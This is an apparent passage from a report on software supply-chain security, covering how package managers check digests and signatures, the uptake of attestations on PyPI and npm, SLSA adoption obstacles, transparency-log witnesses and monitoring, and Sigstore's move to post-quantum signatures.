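According to Larson, PyPI now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old. This prevents an attacker with a stolen token from adding a malicious file to an old version that users have long considered safe. PyPI knows of no case in which anyone has done this.

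TanStack removed `pull_request_target` from its workflows and turned off their caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. GitHub had warned about this trigger for years. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* concludes that nobody should use it. The survey also traces another attack to a similar trigger, which starts a workflow when someone comments on a proposed change. Since October, npm has rejected trusted publishing from workflows started that way.

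## Who checks the signatures and watches the logs?

An attestation protects a package's users only if some program checks it. Registries now produce much of this evidence automatically, but most package managers install packages without checking any signature.

### A test of 25 package managers

Ryan (2026), writing for Trail of Bits in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested what would happen if attackers broke into the registries. Ryan ran each of 25 package managers in a container with a small sample program and sent its downloads through a proxy that inserted malicious code into popular packages. An attack succeeded if the sample program ran that code. Ryan used default settings and assumed that the attacker controlled every server facing the web but had no signing keys.

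Ryan ran the tests with and without a lockfile, in which a project records the exact versions of its dependencies, often with their digests.

| Did it detect the malicious code? | Package managers |
|---|---|
| Yes, even without a lockfile | Go, vcpkg |
| Yes, if the project had a lockfile | Bun, Bundler, Cargo, npm, pnpm, Poetry, SwiftPM, uv, Yarn |
| Only with a lockfile and extra steps | Conda, Gradle, NuGet, pip, Pub |
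| No, or lockfiles do not apply | CocoaPods, Composer, Conan, cpanminus, Gem, Maven, PowerShellGet, PSResourceGet, R |

With a lockfile, 11 of the 25 detected the tampering by default. But a lockfile can't protect the first download. If the registry is already compromised when a developer adds a package, the lockfile records the malicious file's digest and every later check passes.

Of the others, some keep no digests, some use them insecurely, and some compare them only if the developer changes the configuration. Ryan attributes this to deliberate design choices, competing priorities and the difficulty of making strict checks convenient for developers.

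The results for signatures were worse. Only Go checks them by default. Six package managers, including npm and Maven, can check them once the developer configures this. Nine more, including pip and uv, lack some or all of the code to verify existing signatures. The other nine have no signatures to check. Installing a package from npm or PyPI in the usual way therefore doesn't check its Sigstore attestations, although the npm registry checks provenance when it accepts an upload.

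RubyGems is similar. It has accepted Sigstore attestations since November 2024, and a change merged in April 2026 creates them automatically for some releases. It also has an older certificate system, but Nesbitt notes that `gem install` checks those signatures only if the user passes a trust policy. By contrast, the standard installers on Debian and Fedora accept only packages that the distribution built and signed.

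Go passed because its client checks a log. Google's *Supply chain security for Go, Part 2* (2023) describes a public database, built on a transparency log, that holds the SHA-256 digest of every public Go module. The `go` command compares each download with this database, including the first download of a module, so a compromised server cannot give one user different code from everyone else. Google argues that such a database would have exposed an attack on test versions of the AI library PyTorch, in which the `torchtriton` package on PyPI differed from the one PyTorch had served itself.

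But Go's database contains no build records. If a version is malicious when it first appears, the database records its digest and every check passes. These checks would not have stopped an attack like the one on TanStack, where the registry served exactly what the attacker had published.

Even a check that a developer has switched on may not run. In May 2026 a contributor to Nx, a build tool, installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. The project had set a seven-day waiting period, but it also required an old version of pnpm that did not support the setting. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that pnpm skipped the check and installed the package. The malware stole credentials that contributed to a malicious release of Nx's editor extension a week later.

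### How many packages have attestations?

Since 29 October 2024, PyPI's publishing step for GitHub has created attestations by default for projects that use trusted publishing. Willison, in *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, passes on an estimate that this allowed roughly 20,000 packages to attest to their origin without any changes. The figure counts packages that could produce attestations from then on, including some that had not made a release, and they were a small minority of PyPI's projects.

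npm introduced provenance in April 2023 as an option that publishers had to request, and made it automatic for most trusted publishing only in July 2025. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* dates the adoption of signed attestations by Homebrew to May 2024 and by Maven Central to January 2025. These dates show when each registry began to support attestations, which may be long before most of its packages have them.

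Publishing became automatic, but users still had to do the verification themselves. When PyPI (2024) announced its attestations, it told publishers that they did not need to change anything. It offered users who wanted to verify a file a web page and an API for fetching the evidence.

*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) argues that signing is adopted unevenly partly because producers and consumers both have to act, and neither has much incentive. Each side also has reason to wait for the other. pip can't require attestations today, because it would have to reject most of PyPI. But as long as pip accepts packages without attestations, a publisher gains little by adding one. An installer could start by rejecting a new release that lacks an attestation only if the project's earlier releases had them.

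*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) compared eight package systems, including npm, PyPI, Maven and Go. None required both publishers and registries to sign and also made the user's client enforce that requirement. McCann's company proposes a system that would do so.

### What hinders SLSA adopters?

*Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework for Software Supply Chain Security* (Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues, 2024) examines the challenges for software producers. The researchers collected 1,523 GitHub issues that mentioned SLSA, from 233 repositories, dated June 2021 to September 2023. They sorted the issues with a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, then read 179 of them closely and identified four obstacles.

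| Obstacle | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex implementation | 901 | A developer could not work out how to tell the provenance tool which file to describe |
| Unclear communication | 357 | Terms such as "hosted" and "hermetic build" confused readers |
| Limited feasibility | 219 | A project with one maintainer has nobody to review changes |
| Unclear relevance | 46 | Someone asked whether any SLSA level helps against Trojan horses |

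The counts show how many issues fell under each topic, but many of those issues may not be complaints. The repositories either belonged to SLSA or used its tools, so the study provides little evidence about projects that looked at SLSA and gave up.

Some of this has improved since 2023. Developers on GitHub, npm and PyPI can now get signed attestations with little configuration, although PyPI's default attestation is not build provenance. People in the study asked for a track that covers the build system, and SLSA now has one in draft. SLSA puts review requirements in the separate Source track, so a lone maintainer can still reach Build level 3. Tamanna and colleagues also report a suggestion that lone maintainers could review each other's projects.

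Participants also complained that there was no standard place to store attestations, and registries still keep them in different places, but Sigstore (2026) reports that Cosign's third version now uses Sigstore's bundle as its default format. Even security companies seem to find the SLSA levels confusing, judging by the argument over which level TanStack had reached.

### How witnesses prevent a split log

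A log operator can equivocate, showing different histories to different people, and so deceive even a client that checks every proof. The usual remedy is a witness, an outside party that signs a log's checkpoints after checking that each extends the previous one.

Under the specification *tlog witness*, it works roughly like this:

1. The log's operator sends the witness a new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
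2. The witness checks the log's signature on the new checkpoint and compares the old size with its own records.
3. It checks the consistency proof.
4. It signs the checkpoint and saves it for the next comparison.

The new signature is called a cosignature. According to *tlog cosignature*, it covers the whole body of the checkpoint and the time of signing.

Suppose a witness last signed a log with six entries. The operator then makes two versions with eight entries, version A for the victim, which contains a forged signature, and version B for everyone else. Both begin with the same six entries, so either would pass the witness's check. But once the witness has signed one version, it will refuse the other, because no valid consistency proof exists between two logs of the same size with different roots.

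With several witnesses, the operator could try to show version A to some and version B to others. Verifiers can prevent this by requiring cosignatures from a quorum of q out of n witnesses. An honest witness signs only one version, but a dishonest one may sign both. If f witnesses are dishonest, the operator can collect at most n + f cosignatures across the two versions and needs 2q. The attack is therefore possible only if:

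```
2q ≤ n + f
```

With five witnesses and a quorum of three, a log operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting checkpoints accepted. The checkpoints need six signatures in total, which five witnesses can supply if one of them signs both. Raising the quorum to four means the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but verifiers would then reject new checkpoints whenever two witnesses were offline.

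The people who monitor the log must also require the quorum of cosignatures. Otherwise, the operator could collect cosignatures for one version of the log and give the monitors a different version that has none.

The formula also assumes that the witnesses are independent. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, held by trusted custodians. TrustFabric, the team that operates them, counts the network as a single organisation for reputation purposes, so a verifier should hesitate to treat the devices as 15 separate witnesses. IPng Networks, a separate operator, also runs witnesses, but its *Certificate Transparency* labels two of them as testing and staging. In spring 2026, transparency.dev was still preparing its own production witness.

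Witnesses do not read the entries. They would sign a checkpoint for a log full of malware, provided that the log only grew.

### Rekor's witnesses and Microsoft's enclaves

Sigstore released Rekor v2 in October 2025 with a promise that witnessing would follow soon, and the next version enabled it on 10 November. It is less clear how many independent witnesses sign the public log, or whether ordinary clients reject a checkpoint without their cosignatures. A client that ignores cosignatures gains no protection from them. Most new signatures also don't go into the log that was designed for witnesses, because Sigstore's public service still uses Rekor v1 by default.

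A verifier could instead require entries in several logs run by different operators. However, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a bug in Sigstore's Go library that let one compromised log supply all the required entries, because the library counted entries without checking that they came from different logs. Version 1.2.0 fixed the bug.

SCITT leaves each service to decide how to prevent equivocation. Microsoft's Signing Transparency relies on hardware enclaves, which are meant to stop even its administrators from signing two histories. As a second check, auditors can browse the ledger through Microsoft's Ledger Explorer and verify the ledger's receipts. Microsoft says this verification focuses on whether a statement is intact, not on its contents.

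An attacker must corrupt the operator and enough witnesses, whatever hardware they use, to show a victim a false version of a witnessed log. With Microsoft's service, one serious flaw in the enclave could be enough. Auditors might discover the false history only after somebody had relied on it, or miss it if the attacker showed them only the honest version. A quorum of independent witnesses therefore seems to protect better against a dishonest operator, but Microsoft's enclaves already protect a service in production, while public witness networks are still being built.

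### Who monitors the logs?

Witnesses make sure that everyone sees the same log, but the owner of an identity still has to search it for signatures they did not make. To do this, they compare the log with a list of genuine releases, because a signature from a hijacked workflow looks normal on its own.

NVIDIA moved its AICR tool to Rekor v2 so that it could monitor the log. Rekor v1 can't be searched by the workflow identity in a certificate, so a monitor has to read every entry, one at a time. Rekor v2 supplies entries in bundles of 256. NVIDIA estimates that this makes a scan about 100 times faster, and a single worker process can keep up.

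NVIDIA's move to Rekor v2 leaves a gap because Rekor v1 still accepts new entries and NVIDIA's verification tool accepts signatures from both logs. Someone who stole NVIDIA's release identity could presumably record a malicious signature in v1, where a monitor that reads only v2 would not find it. NVIDIA could close the gap by rejecting v1 entries made after it switched.

Smaller projects are unlikely to write their own scanner, but they have some help:

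- Sigstore's `rekor-monitor` program watches for chosen identities, and now supports v2.
- Google's open-source security team publishes a copy of the public Rekor log as a database that anyone can query, as OpenSSF announced. Users have to trust that the copy is complete.
- OpenSSF is paying for a website that monitors Rekor, and an early version of its code was public by spring 2026.

Monitoring also depends on what verifiers check. Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* describes a flaw in Cosign before versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4. An attacker who had stolen a signing identity could put an unrelated Rekor entry in a bundle, and Cosign would accept it. The attacker's signature would not have to appear in the log, so even constant monitoring by the identity's owner could miss it.

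An alert comes only after the signature exists. The GHAPPIER and TanStack attackers needed only minutes, so a monitor that checked once a day would probably not have caught either attack in progress. It could still have shown the owners which workflow the attacker had used, and other users which versions to remove.

### How long does the evidence last?

A Sigstore bundle can remain valid long after Sigstore freezes the log that recorded it. Sigstore advises signers to keep the inclusion proof with the artifact instead of fetching it again later. A verifier can then check the proof offline if its trusted root still lists the old log's public key. Sigstore plans to freeze Rekor v1 eventually and has promised a year's notice.

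Outdated verification and signing tools can cause problems sooner than old evidence does. Versions of Cosign before 2.6.0 cannot verify entries in Rekor v2, so a company that never updates its verifier may reject a genuine new release. NVIDIA's signing tool may record a signature in Rekor v1 instead of v2 if its list of log addresses is outdated, though it writes a warning to its own log.

When Sigstore replaces or withdraws a key, clients get the update through TUF. An attacker who controls the download server might send them an older list of trusted keys that still includes a stolen one. *Signing is for the bad days* explains that TUF's version numbers can only go up, so clients refuse the older list. But a hospital that checks software on an isolated network, using a trusted root it saved two years ago, does not get these updates. It could still trust a key that Sigstore withdrew last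 year.

Replacing a key also does nothing about genuine signatures on malware, such as those on the TanStack packages. npm can remove the packages, but a company that has already copied them to its own servers has to block those versions itself.

### The move to post-quantum signatures

If a quantum computer let an attacker recover Sigstore's private keys, the most dangerous loss would be the log's own key. Hayden-IO, in *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, compares what an attacker could do with each key:

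| Key the attacker recovers | What the attacker can do | Would the log expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A signer's key | Sign files with that key | Yes |
| An identity provider's key | Obtain certificates in other people's names | Yes |
| Fulcio's key | Forge certificates | Yes |
| Rekor's key | Forge proofs of inclusion, and so hide any of the other attacks | No |

Witnesses would not help if their keys used the same kind of algorithm, because the attacker could forge the cosignatures too.

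Hayden-IO proposed signing each Rekor v2 checkpoint with both Ed25519, a current algorithm, and ML-DSA-65, a post-quantum one. Suppose an attack on current algorithms became known when the log had 50 million entries. Verifiers could then require post-quantum signatures on all later artifacts but still accept the earlier ones if the checkpoint's ML-DSA signature was valid. That signature would prove that the entries existed before the attack, so nobody would have to re-sign old releases. The proposal was still marked as work to do.

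The dual-signing proposal also reversed Sigstore's earlier priorities. In June 2025, the project wanted to let people sign with post-quantum keys as soon as possible and convert its own services later, once reliable Go software existed (Sigstore, 2025). Under the proposal, the public log would not accept post-quantum signatures on artifacts because they are too large. An ML-DSA-65 public key takes up 1,952 bytes, compared with 65 for Sigstore's current default, and a signature from the stronger ML-DSA-87 takes up 4,627 bytes, according to OpenSSF. Blauzvern's newer design, presented in autumn 2026, is meant to store less data.

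SCITT can adopt the same algorithm, ML-DSA, without a new envelope. RFC 9964 specifies how to use it in COSE, as Musings on Digital Identity's *Post-Quantum Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (2026) reports. Each service and verifier still has to support it. Some witnesses have also started adopting ML-DSA. For example, IPng Networks publishes an ML-DSA key alongside an Ed25519 key for its witnesses.

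Google and Cloudflare have both brought forward their deadlines for switching to post-quantum cryptography to 2029, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sectigo launches Private PQC to enable post-quantum certificate testing in existing workflows* (2026). That leaves little time to wait for smaller signatures. The US standards agency NIST has advanced nine other post-quantum signature schemes to the third round of a competition, but Cloudflare's *ML-DSA will have to do* argues that none will be ready in time for the first migration.

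Relying on ML-DSA alone would be risky, because its security depends on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard to solve. If an attack on those problems broke ML-DSA, Sigstore would have to switch again. Trail of Bits has also written a Go version of LMS, a scheme whose security depends only on a hash function. An LMS signer must never use the same one-time key twice, because an attacker could then forge signatures. LMS suits a release workflow that signs one file and discards its key, but avoiding key reuse is harder to guarantee for a log that signs checkpoints for months and may have to restart from a backup.
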